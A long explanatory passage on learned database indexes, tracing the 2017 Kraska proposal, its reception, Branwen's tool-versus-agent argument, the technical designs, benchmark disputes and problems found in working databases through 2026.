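# Learned index structures as evidence that learned systems replace hand-written ones

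## The 2017 proposal and the argument built on it

A learned index is a database index that uses a model fitted to the stored data to predict where a record lies. Tim Kraska and four co-authors proposed the idea in December 2017, in work they did at Google. Engineers had tuned conventional indexes for decades, so the suggestion that a trained model could beat them drew attention well beyond database research. Some readers took it as an early sign that machine learning would displace hand-written code throughout software. The essayist Gwern Branwen cited it in arguing that competition favours AI systems that act on their own over systems that only give answers.

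### What the models were meant to replace

An index lets a database find a record by its key, such as a customer number or a timestamp, without reading every record. The standard index for sorted data is the B-tree, a tree of pages in which each page lists ranges of keys and points to a page for each range. A lookup starts at the root page and at each step follows the pointer for the range that contains the key. If every page splits its range a hundred ways, the first step narrows 100 million records to 1 million, the second to 10,000, the third to 100, and the fourth reaches the record. Because the keys stay sorted, a B-tree also handles range queries, such as a request for every order placed in March.

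A hash table gives up that order for speed. A fixed formula, the hash function, turns the key into a slot number, and the database goes straight to that slot. The formula is designed to spread keys evenly, so two neighbouring timestamps usually end up far apart and the table doesn't speed up range queries.

A Bloom filter only tests whether an item is in a set. It is a row of bits that all start at zero. Adding an item sets a few bits to one, at positions that several hash functions pick, and checking for an item means reading the bits at its positions. If any of them is zero, the item was never added. If all of them are one, the item is probably in the set, though other items may have set the same bits. The filter therefore gives some false positives but no false negatives, so a database can use it to avoid many disk reads for items that aren't there.

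Much other systems code consists of heuristics, rules of thumb that programmers use because they usually work. For instance, a full cache may discard the item that has gone unused longest. A B-tree always finds the record in a bounded number of steps, so it is not quite a heuristic. But like heuristics, it is designed to work on any data and takes little advantage of the patterns in the data it holds.

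Machine learning offers two different ways to exploit such patterns. In supervised learning, a program gets examples with the right answers, called labels, and adjusts a model until its outputs are close to them. In reinforcement learning, the program isn't given the right answers. It tries actions, receives a number (the reward) that measures how well things went, and shifts towards the actions that bring higher rewards. It learns only about actions it has tried, so it has to explore, and some of what it tries will turn out badly.

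### "Indexes are models"

*The Case for Learned Index Structures* (Kraska, Beutel and colleagues, 2017) begins with the sentence "Indexes are models" and applies it literally to each structure in turn. A B-tree takes a key and returns a page, which amounts to predicting that the record, if it exists, lies within one page's length of a certain position. A hash table predicts a key's position in an unsorted array. A Bloom filter classifies keys as present or absent. Other models can then do the same jobs, provided designers restore the guarantees that the old structures gave.

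The gain comes from knowing how the keys are distributed. Suppose a table holds a million records whose keys run without gaps from 1 million upwards. A B-tree still searches level by level for each record, although one multiplication and one addition would give its exact position. Real data are seldom so regular, and building a special index by hand for every dataset takes too much engineering time. Kraska and colleagues proposed using machine learning to find the pattern and generate the index automatically.

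A fitted model makes errors, but an index must return correct results. For sorted data, a short search around the predicted position finds the record. More generally, Kraska and colleagues pair the model with an auxiliary structure that guarantees correct results, so a learned index still contains conventional code. In their own first tests, on several real datasets, they reported lookups up to 70% faster than with a cache-optimised B-tree, using an order of magnitude less memory.

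Kraska and his coauthors also expected the same principle to replace other components of database systems, and thought that success could bring "a radical departure from the way systems are currently developed". Yet in the same introduction they wrote, "we do not argue to completely replace traditional index structures with learned indexes", and described the approach as a complement to existing work. Their promising results were for read-only analytical workloads, and they left write-heavy ones as an open problem. The disclaimer seems to conflict with the abstract, which posits that models can replace all existing index structures. The two statements are compatible if the abstract is about what is possible and the disclaimer is about what people should do, but that distinction was easy to miss.

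### The reception, and Dean's talk

Readers quickly lost sight of the paper's disclaimer. *The Case for Learned Index Structures* (2017), a blog post that borrowed the paper's title and gathered reactions to it, quotes Nick Schrock's summary that "machine-learned indexes can replace B-Trees, Hash Indexes, and Bloom Filters", without mentioning the disclaimer. *Paper Summary. The Case for Learned Index Structures*, posted the day after the paper appeared, was more careful. Its author wrote that if the research bore more fruit, people might look back and say that "the indexes were first to fall", followed by sorting, query optimisation and joins. Christopher Manning, a Stanford professor, summed up the paper as "Machine Learning Just Ate Algorithms In One Large Bite". Kraska (2018), in *Learned Index Structures*, showed Manning's line to an audience at Microsoft Research under the heading "Comments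 on Social Media". He followed it immediately with a slide headed "Disclaimer", and warned near the end of the talk that the method was "Not An Almighty Solution".

Jeff Dean, a co-author of the paper and a leader of the Google Brain research group, made the wider case for using machine learning in computer systems that December at NIPS, the machine-learning conference now called NeurIPS. *Machine Learning in Computer Systems* (Weissman, 2019) later reproduced his slides for a university course. Dean argued that operating systems, compilers and storage systems made little use of machine learning and should make a great deal. He objected that heuristics have to work well in the general case, so they generally don't adapt to how people actually use a system or take account of the available context.

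One of his worked examples was device placement, the task of assigning the parts of a large neural network to different processors. Dean's colleagues trained a model to do this by reinforcement learning. The model proposed a placement, the system ran it, and the measured time per step served as the reward. Its placements ran 19.7% faster than a human expert's for an image model and 19.3% faster for a translation model. The talk then covered learned indexes in a separate part that did not involve reinforcement learning.

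Dean then asked where else one could use learning, and answered, "Anywhere We're Using Heuristics To Make a Decision!" His examples included the order in which a compiler schedules instructions, how long a network waits before resending data, what an operating system keeps in its cache, and the physical layout of chips. He also included the many command-line settings that programmers leave to users, who mostly keep the defaults. Another slide was titled "Meta-learn everything".

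The slides also gave two conditions for success: a numeric measure to optimise and a clean interface for fitting learning into existing systems. The following spring, Dean still called the second an open area (Hart 2018, *Transcript of Jeff Dean at ScaledML 2018*). The abstract of his 2022 talk to a NeurIPS workshop is more modest. It describes "learned choices" placed in the middle of existing hand-coded software, which would leave most of the hand-written program in place.

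### Branwen's essay

Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* belongs to a different debate, about whether people can make advanced AI safe by denying it the power to act. A tool AI only gives answers, which people then act on or ignore, while an agent AI takes actions itself. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, had argued for tool AIs in a May 2012 post, listed under *tool ai* on the forum LessWrong, with Google Maps as his standard example. In his account, both kinds of system calculate which action would score best on some measure. The tool then shows the result to a user, while the agent carries out the action. He argued that programmers can choose the safer version as long as they can separate the two steps.

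Branwen thinks that choice is unstable for two reasons, the first of which is economic. A person who must approve each action slows the process down, and this delay matters more as the machine improves. If human oversight accounts for half the delay in a trading system's decisions, no improvement to the algorithm can make the system more than twice as fast unless the person is removed. Users also want results more than advice. Someone who asks for directions would rather already be at the destination. Branwen allows that law and the fear of disasters may hold adoption back, but the pressure remains. The "want" in the title is a figure of speech for this pressure and doesn't imply that the software has desires.

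The other reason is that agency makes a system more intelligent, even at tasks that look like pure prediction. Branwen counts many of a system's internal choices as actions. A network can choose which parts of an input to attend to and how long to keep computing. During training, it can choose which examples to study, how large a correction to make, and what new data to collect in the areas where it has learned least. A search procedure can also pick the network's architecture. One of the examples is AlphaGo, the Go program from Google's sister company DeepMind, which first learned to predict human moves and went from professional to superhuman strength only by playing against itself.

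Branwen also gives a short proof. An agent can always choose not to act and so behave as a tool, so the best agent does at least as well as the best tool. This holds only if the agent has enough data to learn when acting is useless and a long enough horizon to make up for what it loses by exploring. Those conditions matter a lot in practice. Elsewhere in the essay, Branwen concedes that systems with more choices are harder to build and can need much more computation to train, and that reinforcement learning, because it can solve any problem, is rarely the best way to solve a given one.

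Database indexes appear in a single passage, in the part on actions internal to a computation. Branwen writes there that Dean asks where to use reinforcement-learning techniques in today's systems, answers "everywhere", and lists some places. The list includes "B-tree indexes/Bloom filters for databases", between the placement of programs on servers and the partitioning of graphs. In the slides, however, Dean asked where else to use *learning* and named reinforcement learning only for device placement. Branwen's reading has some basis, because Dean's closing sketch of a general interface involves making a sequence of choices and eventually getting feedback about them, which is essentially reinforcement learning. That description fits the caches and schedulers on the list well, but the indexes badly.

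Branwen wrote the essay in 2016, before learned indexes existed, and added the passage on B-trees no earlier than December 2017, when the paper came out. In the newsletter *December 2017 News* (2017), Branwen linked Dean's slides and the paper, remarked that small neural networks had, surprisingly, proved worthwhile inside databases, and concluded that "Truly, all tool AIs want to be agent AIs." Later additions to the passage cite research from as late as 2022. "Everything becomes learned" reasonably describes the line of thought from the paper through Dean's talk to the essay, but the phrase is not Branwen's.

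### From learned to agentic

Neither Dean nor Branwen sets the inference out step by step. To get from a faster index to a world of AI agents, it needs four premises:

1. Learned components perform better than the hand-written ones they would replace.
2. Better performance brings adoption.
3. What holds for indexes holds across software.
4. The pressure that favours learned components also favours agents over tools.

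Benchmarks and the later history of working systems provide evidence about the first three premises. To check whether the learned index supports the premise about agents, one only needs to look at how the index works.

A learned index is trained by supervised learning. The training examples are the keys in a sorted array, the labels are their positions, and training adjusts the model until its predictions are close to the labels. This requires no reward or exploration, because the array already contains every right answer. In device placement, by contrast, nobody knows the best way to spread a network over four processors until somebody has tried some arrangements and timed them, so a method that learns from trial and error can help. Looking up a key in a learned index also leaves the array unchanged, so a prediction doesn't affect what the model will face next.

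Branwen's economic argument does not apply either. It depends on saving time by removing a person who stands between the machine's answer and the resulting action. No one ever approved a B-tree's lookups, so replacing the B-tree with a model changes how the database computes a position but does not change human oversight.

The best defence of Branwen is that choices about a system's own computation also count as actions. The 2017 design, the recursive model index (RMI), makes such a choice when its first model selects which second model will run. Kraska and colleagues say they took inspiration from mixtures of experts, networks that send each input to one of several specialised parts, and Branwen mentions mixtures of experts just before Dean's list. So the learned index is not out of place in that part of the essay.

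But if choosing the next step of a computation is enough for agency, then the hand-written index was already an agent and the learned one adds nothing. The root page of a B-tree also picks which page the database reads next, and any "if" statement in any program makes the same kind of choice. Counting only learned choices does not solve the problem, because the first model in an RMI learns by fitting positions, like the others. Kraska's slides give its training objective as a squared error between predicted and true position. The choice of the second model follows from the prediction by simple arithmetic, and training does not reward the first model for choosing well.

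The process that builds the index is a better candidate for an agent than the index itself. Kraska and colleagues built a framework that automatically generates and tests different index configurations, and Branwen counts an automated search over designs as a form of action. This search at least involves trial and feedback, but it happens while the index is being built, and the finished index is a fixed function from keys to positions. The learned index therefore shows that a system can be learned without being agentic. This does not refute the essay's case for agents, which has other and stronger support, above all AlphaGo.

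Eric Drexler, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, made the opposite forecast in a 2019 report, *Reframing Superintelligence*. By Branwen's summary, Drexler argues that narrow tools will win out economically despite the benefits of agency and the spread of reinforcement learning. Drexler does not dismiss worries about agents. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*, a forum comment that takes the other side, quotes his later statement that their importance is "assumed, not debated". He and Branwen disagree about which kind of system will do most of the work. A model that turns keys into positions is about as narrow as a tool can be, so if learned indexes had displaced B-trees everywhere, the result would have supported Drexler's forecast at least as well as Branwen's.

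## How a learned index works, and whether learning made it fast

A learned index estimates a key's position in a sorted array from the share of stored keys at or below that key. This share, F(key), is given by the cumulative distribution function (CDF), and the key's position is F(key) × N, where N is the number of keys. In a table of 200 million records, a key with F = 0.25 is at position 50 million. An exact copy of F would be as long as the list of keys, so the index stores a compact model of F and the model's maximum error.

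### Ten keys and a line

For the keys 1, 17, 33, 41, 46, 50, 58, 69, 86 and 99, the best-fitting line is approximately position = 0.1 × key + 0.5.

| Key | 1 | 17 | 33 | 41 | 46 | 50 | 58 | 69 | 86 | 99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Predicted position | 0.6 | 2.2 | 3.8 | 4.6 | 5.1 | 5.5 | 6.3 | 7.4 | 9.1 | 10.4 |
| Error | −0.4 | +0.2 | +0.8 | +0.6 | +0.1 | −0.5 | −0.7 | −0.6 | +0.1 | +0.4 |

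After fitting the line, the program runs it on every stored key and records the largest overestimate and underestimate, here 0.8 and 0.7. To look up key 69, it computes a position of 7.4. The true position can't be below 7.4 − 0.8 = 6.6 or above 7.4 + 0.7 = 8.1, so the program checks positions 7 and 8 and finds the key at 8. A search for key 70 checks the same two positions. Neither holds 70, so the key isn't in the array. Binary search, which halves the search range at each step, could need four comparisons.

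The whole index is four numbers: a slope, an intercept and two errors. It would still be four numbers for a million keys, as long as they lay near a line. But if the last key were 9,999 instead of 99, the best line would predict roughly position 5 for each of the other nine keys, and the search window would cover most of the array.

### The last mile

Kraska and colleagues first tried a single neural network with two layers of 32 neurons, trained on 200 million timestamps from a web server's log. One prediction took about 80,000 nanoseconds (ns), before any search, while a B-tree needed about 300 ns and binary search over the full array about 900 ns. Much of the delay came from TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software, which adds a large fixed overhead to each call. Faster code could reduce that overhead, but it would not make the network's predictions more precise.

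From a distance a CDF usually looks smooth, and one model can easily narrow 100 million positions down to 10,000. Up close the curve is jagged, and getting from thousands of positions to hundreds is much harder. Kraska's team called this the "last mile", and a formula in their appendix shows why it is hard. If the keys are random draws from a distribution that the model matches perfectly, chance alone still moves a typical key in the middle of a 200-million-key array about 7,000 places from its predicted position. To do better, a model has to memorise the random variation in one particular dataset. That takes many parameters, and a standard neural network uses all of them for every prediction.

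The recursive model index (RMI) avoids this problem by using one model to select another, so the first model only has to be roughly right. With 200 million keys and 100,000 second-stage models, a predicted position of 50 million, a quarter of the way through the keys, selects model 25,000. Each second-stage model fits only 2,000 keys on average and stores its own worst errors. A lookup evaluates two models however many the index holds, and it doesn't search between the stages, whereas a B-tree lookup searches a page at every level.

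Training also starts with the first model, which the program fits to all the keys. The program uses that model's predictions to assign each key to one of the small models in the second stage, then fits each small model to the keys assigned to it. If a small model's worst error exceeds a set limit, the program can replace that model with a B-tree. On extremely irregular data, it would replace every model in the second stage, which limits how poorly the index can perform.

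### The 2017 measurements

For the main tests, Kraska and colleagues used three sets of integer keys: 200 million longitudes of map features, 200 million web-log timestamps, and 190 million synthetic values from a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of large values. The web log was close to a worst case for the method because lectures, lunch breaks and holidays at the university that ran the site complicated its traffic patterns. The table compares an RMI with 100,000 second-stage models to a B-tree with 128 keys per page, the fastest page size they tried. The sizes in the table exclude the sorted data.

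| Data | RMI lookup | B-tree lookup | RMI size | B-tree size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map | 82 ns | 265 ns | 1.53 MB | 13.11 MB |
| Web log | 144 ns | 260 ns | 1.53 MB | 12.98 MB |
| Log-normal | 152 ns | 263 ns | 1.53 MB | 12.46 MB |

Learned indexes did less well on strings. On 10 million document identifiers from a Google product, the B-tree took 1,288 ns and the plain learned index 1,605 ns or more. The best variant, which concentrated its search around the prediction, took 1,155 ns, only 1.12 times as fast as the B-tree. Running the model on a string was slow. The team expected graphics chips and other accelerators to remove this delay, but it ran all its tests on ordinary processors.

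A CDF model used as a hash function cut conflicts, in which two keys land in the same slot, by 27 to 78%. For a list of 1.7 million phishing addresses, a small neural network with a Bloom filter for the addresses it missed used 36% less memory than a Bloom filter alone, at a 1% false-positive rate.

Neural networks played a smaller part in the integer results than the publicity suggested. The second-stage models were straight lines, because more complex models weren't worth the extra computation there. For the first stage, the team tried networks with up to two hidden layers and found that those with none, which are just linear regressions, could be among the best.

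### Interpolation and cuckoo hashing

Thomas Neumann, a database researcher at the Technical University of Munich, replied within weeks in a post on the blog Database Architects, *The Case for B-Tree Index Structures* (2017). He agreed that an index should adapt to its data but doubted that this required a neural network. Each inner page of a B-tree already lists keys with their approximate positions. If a search key lies a third of the way between two listed keys, the program can guess that its position is a third of the way between theirs and start searching there. Neumann applied this interpolation at every level and shrank his B-trees to the size of the learned indexes.

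On the log-normal data, Neumann's 1.53 MB tree was off by 3 positions on average. By his reading of the paper, the most accurate learned index of that size was off by 8 and a simpler one by about 17,000. On the map data the learned index was more accurate, with an average error of 2 positions compared with 22 for the tree. His log-normal lookups took 156 to 171 ns, while the published times for learned indexes ranged from 152 to 178 ns. Neumann warned that the results might not be comparable, since he had neither the team's code nor details of its hardware.

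In a later revision of the paper, Kraska and colleagues tested their own version of this idea, a 1.5 MB B-tree with interpolation search, on log-normal data. The B-tree took 280 ns, and a learned index of the same size took 105 ns. This doesn't settle the matter, because Neumann had compared times from different machines and Kraska's team had written the B-tree program itself. But Neumann was right that an index didn't need a neural network, since the learned index in this test had none. Its first stage was a linear regression on quantities such as the key, its square and its logarithm, and its second stage consisted of straight lines.

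In January 2018, Stanford DAWN's *Don't Throw Out Your Algorithms Book Just Yet* separately challenged the learned hash function. It used cuckoo hashing, a method from the early 2000s that gives each key two possible buckets, so a lookup reads at most two places. The table can also be almost full. The Stanford table took 36 ns per lookup and left 1% of its slots empty. The published tables with learned hash functions took nearly twice as long and left at least 5% empty. The Stanford group still liked the idea of learned indexes, but wanted people to try the existing alternatives as well.

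Kraska's team answered that the result depended on the size of the records. The Stanford table stored 32-bit values. With 20-byte records, the same code slowed to 43 ns in the team's tests, and a commercial cuckoo table that handled every special case took 90 ns. A redesigned table with a learned hash function took 35 ns and left no slots empty. The team conceded that ordinary cuckoo hashing was probably still the best choice for small records.

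### Fits with a guaranteed error

Neumann returned to the subject in Database Architects' *Why use learning when you can fit?* (May 2019), after Kraska spoke to his research group. He pointed out that the RMI used one linear function to select another, and asked why that needed machine learning. He fitted a linear spline, a chain of straight line segments joined end to end, to limit the largest error. At 1.53 MB, its predictions were off by an average of 1 position on the log-normal data and 22 on the map data. The test shows that fitting is accurate, but he gave no lookup times to show whether it is fast.

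A limit on the largest error also removes a weakness of the RMI, whose designer chooses the number of models and has to accept the resulting errors. In *The PGM-index* (Ferragina and Vinciguerra, 2019), the designer instead chooses a maximum error ε, and an algorithm finds the smallest number of straight segments that keeps every predicted position within ε positions of the correct one. The algorithm reads the keys in order and extends the current segment as long as some line stays within ε of all its points. When no line does, it starts a new segment.

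Each segment covers at least 2ε keys, however irregular the data, because a flat line through the middle of any 2ε consecutive positions is never off by more than ε. With ε = 64, an array of 200 million keys needs at most about 1.56 million segments. The PGM-index then treats the first key of each segment as a new, shorter array, fits segments to that array, and repeats until one segment remains. This example needs at most four levels, with a short search at each. On fixed data like this, the index's time and space never grow faster than those of a B-tree whose pages split 2ε ways, and on regular data it needs far fewer segments than this maximum.

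*RadixSpline* (Kipf, Marcus and colleagues, 2020) used a similar method. It fitted a spline with a fixed maximum error in a single pass over the data, and added a table for finding the right piece of the spline from the first few bits of a key. Kraska and Neumann were both co-authors.

### A shared benchmark

Both men also took part in the most careful comparison of the period. Marcus, Kipf and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Learned Indexes*, tested the RMI, the PGM-index and RadixSpline with code that the designers of each had tuned. The baselines included an ordinary B-tree, one with interpolation, FAST (a tree built for processors that compare many keys at once), tries (trees that branch on successive pieces of the key), two hash tables and plain binary search. The four datasets each held 200 million real keys: Amazon book popularity, Facebook user IDs, OpenStreetMap locations and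 the times of Wikipedia edits. These are the fastest configurations on a 32-bit version of the Amazon data:

| Structure | Lookup | Size |
|---|---|---|
| RMI | 181 ns | 48 MB |
| RadixSpline | 267 ns | 4 MB |
| PGM-index | 326 ns | 14 MB |
| FAST | 435 ns | 102 MB |
| B-tree with interpolation | 447 ns | 9 MB |
| B-tree | 482 ns | 166 MB |
| Binary search | 742 ns | 0 MB |
| Cuckoo hash table | 115 ns | 1,541 MB |

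The hash table was fastest, but it is very large and can't answer range queries. Among structures that keep keys in order, learned indexes gave the best trade-off between speed and size on three of the four datasets, although on two of those a simple lookup table matched them at sizes above 100 MB. On the OpenStreetMap data, the same lookup table beat nearly every other structure. Those keys are made by converting two-dimensional map locations to one dimension, which leaves little local pattern for a model to fit.

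Marcus and colleagues also looked for the cause of the speed and found that the best single predictor of lookup time was the number of cache misses, occasions when the processor has to wait for data from main memory. A two-stage RMI causes at most two of these before the final search, whereas a B-tree generally causes at least one per level. The benchmark results did not support the 2017 paper's claim that the speed came partly from having fewer branches, the "if" decisions that can stall a processor.

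The benchmark thus counters the early objection that well-tuned conventional indexes would match learned ones. It times isolated lookups of integer keys in a sorted, in-memory array that never changes. It does not test inserts, disk storage or complete database systems.

### Hist-Tree's objection

In *Hist-Tree* (2021), Andrew Crotty accepted these results but disputed the explanation. The learned indexes assumed that the data were sorted, that their range was known and, in some designs, that they would never change. A standard B-tree can't rely on any of this, and its flexibility adds overhead. Crotty believed that the gains came almost entirely from these assumptions, and built a conventional structure on the same assumptions.

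A Hist-Tree divides the range of keys into equal bins and counts the keys in each. It divides crowded bins again until every bin holds only a few keys. Finding a key's bin takes a fast shift of the key's bits at each level, and the structure doesn't fit a curve to the keys. On the benchmark's four datasets, the version that allows updates was 17 to 47% slower than the PGM-index. A compact read-only version was two to three times as fast as the updatable one, 1.1 to 1.8 times as fast as the RMI, and 1.2 to 2.7 times as fast as RadixSpline.

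This is strong evidence that the read-only assumption matters and that curve fitting isn't necessary for top speed. It is weaker evidence that adapting to the data contributes nothing, because a Hist-Tree also adapts, by growing deeper where keys are dense. Crotty's main figures also compare each structure at its fastest setting, regardless of size, and the compact version was usually slower at smaller sizes.

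Kraska's side responded by combining the rival Hist-Tree, in compact form, with RadixSpline. Stoian, Kipf and colleagues (2021) described the combination in *Towards Practical Learned Indexing* and called it a learned index. Their program automatically selected either the Hist-Tree or a simple table to find the right piece of the spline. It used the Hist-Tree only for the Facebook data, where a few enormous keys made the table useless.

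### What theory allows

Kraska and colleagues had hoped that models could make a B-tree's lookup time, which grows with the logarithm of the number of keys N, constant. Later proofs partly support them. Liu (2024), in *Why Are Learned Indexes So Effective but Sometimes Ineffective?*, proved that a PGM-index can, with high probability, find a key in time proportional to log log N. For 200 million keys, log N is about 28 in base 2 and log log N is about 5. Other researchers have proved that a different design takes constant time on average. These proofs rely on assumptions about how the data arise, and they omit the constant factors that determine which index is faster in practice. Liu also examined why the PGM-index underperforms in practice, and a version with a better mix of search methods ran up to 2.31 times as fast as the original.

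*Lower Bounds for the Algorithmic Complexity of Learned Indexes* (Croquevielle, Sokolovskii and Heinis, 2026) examines indexes that divide n keys among K simple final models, as most known designs do. It shows that for some smooth distributions, any such index must misplace keys by about n/K positions, and correcting an error of that size takes time proportional to log(n/K). If K is the square root of n, this is half of log n, so lookup time still grows at the same rate as a B-tree's. For lookups to scale better in the worst case, K must grow almost as fast as n, and then the index takes nearly as much space, in order of growth, as a B-tree. A learned index of this kind can therefore be much smaller than a B-tree or scale better in speed, but none can do both on every dataset. Both are still possible on easy data, such as consecutive numbers.

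### Whether a fitted line is "learned"

By 2021 the leading designs consisted largely of straight lines, and people disagreed about what to call them. Crotty accepted the 2017 paper's premise that all indexes are models, but thought it too broad as a definition of "learned". Under that definition the B-tree would already be learned, which undermines the claim that learned structures are replacing hand-written ones. Crotty proposed calling an index learned only if it explicitly fits a curve to the data. The PGM-index and RadixSpline meet this test and the Hist-Tree does not, although Stoian and colleagues thought the Hist-Tree resembled a learned index because it approximates the data's distribution.

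In 2019, Neumann treated fitting as the alternative to learning. A year later he co-wrote the RadixSpline paper, whose subtitle describes a fitted spline as a "learned index". The spline's fitting algorithm came from a 2008 paper of his on histograms. Ferragina and Vinciguerra called the PGM-index "purely learned", though they took its method of finding segments from earlier research on compressing time series.

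Calling these indexes "learned" is defensible, because linear regression is a standard form of supervised learning and these programs take their parameters from data. But the word suggests a larger change than took place. The fastest designs drew heavily on older numerical methods and little on neural networks, and people still wrote the procedures for fitting and searching. In RadixSpline, the spline points and table entries come from the data, and the rest is about a hundred lines of hand-written C++.

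## Learned indexes in working databases, 2020 to 2026

A working database must do more than look up keys in a fixed array in memory. Users continually add and delete records, and many read and write at once. Much of the data is on disk, which the system reads in blocks of several kilobytes, so predicting the wrong block requires another read. The database must recover every confirmed change after a crash, so it usually logs each change to disk before altering the data. Operators also want a limit on how long any operation can take. Engineers have spent decades refining B-trees to meet these requirements.

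Inserts are the most direct problem for a model. Adding one record in the middle of a packed array of 200 million shifts 100 million others by one place, so the model's predictions for those keys are off by one more position.

### Gaps for new keys

*ALEX* (Ding, Minhas and colleagues, 2019) describes a learned index that leaves room for new keys. The index is a tree whose upper nodes use a linear model to compute which child to visit, without searching, because each child covers a fixed slice of the key range. Each leaf has its own linear model and an array with empty slots scattered among the keys.

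To insert a key, ALEX runs the leaf's model and puts the key in the predicted slot if that slot is free and the keys stay in order. Otherwise it searches nearby for the right place. If another key is already there, ALEX makes room by moving keys one place towards the nearest gap. Later lookups tend to be fast because most keys are in the slots the model predicts. When a prediction is wrong, ALEX checks at growing distances from the predicted slot until it has passed the key, then narrows the range, so it needs no stored error limits.

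Once keys fill 80% of a leaf's slots, ALEX either splits the leaf or copies its keys to a larger array that starts 60% full. On mixtures of reads and writes, ALEX ran up to 4.1 times as fast as a B-tree and was never slower. Its index was up to 2,000 times smaller, not counting the leaves, which take up most of the memory.

Wongkham, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Are Updatable Learned Indexes Ready?*, tested ALEX and four other learned indexes against conventional ones on ten real datasets, with workloads ranging from only lookups to only inserts. They rated each dataset's difficulty by how many straight line segments were needed to fit its keys within a set error. With one thread, the best learned index beat the best conventional one in over 80% of the combinations of dataset and workload. It lost only on hard datasets when at least half of the operations were inserts.

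Most of the memory savings disappeared once the team counted the leaf nodes. Learned indexes then reduced memory use by at most a factor of 3.2, and all of them took more space than HOT, a compact trie. They were also sensitive to changes in the data. When the team loaded ALEX with tweet identifiers, which are easy to fit, and then inserted map locations, which are hard to fit, its throughput fell by up to 52%, while the throughput of conventional indexes barely changed.

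The ranking of the indexes changed when Wongkham and colleagues tested them with multiple threads. LIPP, one of the fastest learned indexes on a single thread, updates statistics in every node that an insert passes through, so all the threads compete for access to the root. ALEX+, a concurrent version of ALEX that the team wrote, handled multiple threads better. They called it "almost ready" because, they argued, most real datasets are easy and most transaction processing consists of reads.

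### Synchronized rebuilds and lost keys

In *Synchronized Rebuilds* (October 2026), Namuganga and Bindschaedler reported problems that the usual benchmarks had missed. They tested 13 indexes, nine of them learned, in more than 4,000 runs with up to 800 million keys.

Benchmarks normally begin with a bulk load, which builds the index from a large sorted set of keys before the timed inserts start. ALEX fills every leaf to 70% during the bulk load and rebuilds a leaf when it reaches 80%. If inserts then spread evenly, all the leaves reach that limit together, when the number of keys has grown by a factor of 0.8 / 0.7. Rebuilding leaves them 60% full, so each later wave of rebuilding comes after further growth by a factor of 0.8 / 0.6. For a bulk load of 100 million keys, this predicts waves at about 114, 152, 203, 271 and 361 million keys. In a single-threaded run that grew to 400 million keys,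 five of the 24 batches of inserts contained those points, and they held 89% of all inserts slower than 100 microseconds. Changing the density settings moved the waves to the newly predicted points.

B-trees also have such waves, but the B-tree in this study splits pages of 31 entries, while an ALEX leaf can hold 32,768. With sixteen threads, rebuilding an ALEX leaf locked it for 440 µs on average and up to 8 ms, and any insert or lookup that reached the leaf while it was locked had to restart from the root.

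The table shows results for sixteen threads inserting 300 million keys into indexes that already held 100 million. ART is a conventional trie, and ALEX+ includes the researchers' bug fixes.

| Index | Time | Inserts over 100 µs | Peak memory | Were all keys still there? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALEX+ | 17.2 s | 70,928 | 18.0 GB | Yes |
| ALEX+ with the remedy below | 17.3 s | 4,029 | 18.6 GB | Yes |
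| LIPP, concurrent version | 102.6 s | 59,047 | 63.4 GB | Yes |
| XIndex | 45.7 s | 4,793 | 30.3 GB | Stalled in 4 of 9 runs |
| FINEdex | 33.8 s | 5,753 | 40.3 GB | Lost keys in 2 of 9 runs |
| B-tree | 25.5 s | 6,943 | 15.4 GB | Yes |
| ART | 21.8 s | 103,187 | 29.4 GB | Yes |

The last column matters most for a database. Before the bug fixes, ALEX+ crashed in one of eight runs that began with a small bulk load and used 32 threads, and in three others it lost between 19% and 92% of a sample of keys. The standard test program missed the losses because it counts reported successes and never reads the keys back. These are bugs in research code and don't follow from the idea of predicting positions. After Namuganga and Bindschaedler fixed three defects, ALEX+ kept every key in 120 runs. XIndex and FINEdex ran with a substitute for one of Intel's math routines, which may have contributed to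 their failures.

The remedy for the waves came from conventional database engineering. While ALEX+ rebuilds a leaf, new keys go into a small temporary buffer, and lookups read both the buffer and the old leaf. Background threads do most of the rebuilding, which requires spare processor cores. The remedy makes performance worse when keys arrive in ascending order, as timestamps and order numbers often do. In a test with ascending keys, the number of slow inserts rose from 59,272 to 94,112 and the run took 40% longer.

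### Files that never change

Another way to deal with inserts is to store data so that the model never has to handle them. The LSM-tree (log-structured merge tree), a storage design used in many large databases, makes this easy. It writes each change to a log for crash recovery and then adds it to a sorted table in memory, the memtable. When the memtable is full, the database writes its contents to disk as a sorted file and starts a new memtable. It never edits these files. A background process called compaction merges them into larger files, drops outdated records and deletes the old files. A lookup checks the memtable first and then the files from newest to oldest, using Bloom filters to skip most of the files that lack the key. Within a file, it finds the right block using "fence pointers", an index that lists one key per block.

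Each file therefore nearly matches the conditions of the 2017 experiments, because its keys are sorted and don't move. The database can fit a model while it writes the file, and the model's error limit holds for as long as the file exists. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Learned Indexes in LSM-tree Systems*, added six learned indexes to LevelDB, a small LSM-tree database. All six gave faster lookups than fence pointers with the same amount of memory, and training them added little overhead to compaction. Making the models more precise helped little once the predicted range was no larger than a disk block, since the database has to read the whole block anyway.

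*Learned Indexes for a Google-scale Disk-based Database* (Abu-Libdeh, Altınbüken and colleagues, 2020) describes a test of the idea in a much larger system, Google's distributed database Bigtable. Bigtable's standard index has two levels. The top level stays in memory, but the system may have to fetch parts of the lower level from disk before it can fetch the data.

The team replaced both levels with a linear regression that estimates how many bytes of data come before a key. Dividing the estimate by the desired block size gives a block number. With 32 KB blocks, an estimate of 1,000 KB gives block 31. Bigtable writes each record into the block calculated for its key. A lookup therefore always goes to the right block, and the model's errors only make some blocks larger than others.

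In a Bigtable test on a table of 256 million rows, a learned index cut the average time for a single-row read by 36% and raised throughput by 55%. For scans of 100 rows, the improvements were 22% and 28%. The gains came from the index's smaller size, which meant the servers did not have to fetch and decompress index blocks. The model's faster calculation contributed little, because it saves nanoseconds on a request that takes milliseconds. The test conditions favoured the learned index. The keys were random integers, which a straight line fits well, and each of the five servers had only 4 GB of memory, which put a large index at a disadvantage.

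Abu-Libdeh and colleagues called these results preliminary and did not report deploying the index. In *Towards instance-optimized data systems*, Kraska (2021) wrote that Google had "integrated" learned indexes into Bigtable, but that word could equally describe the experiment or a deployment.

### MountDB and the cold start

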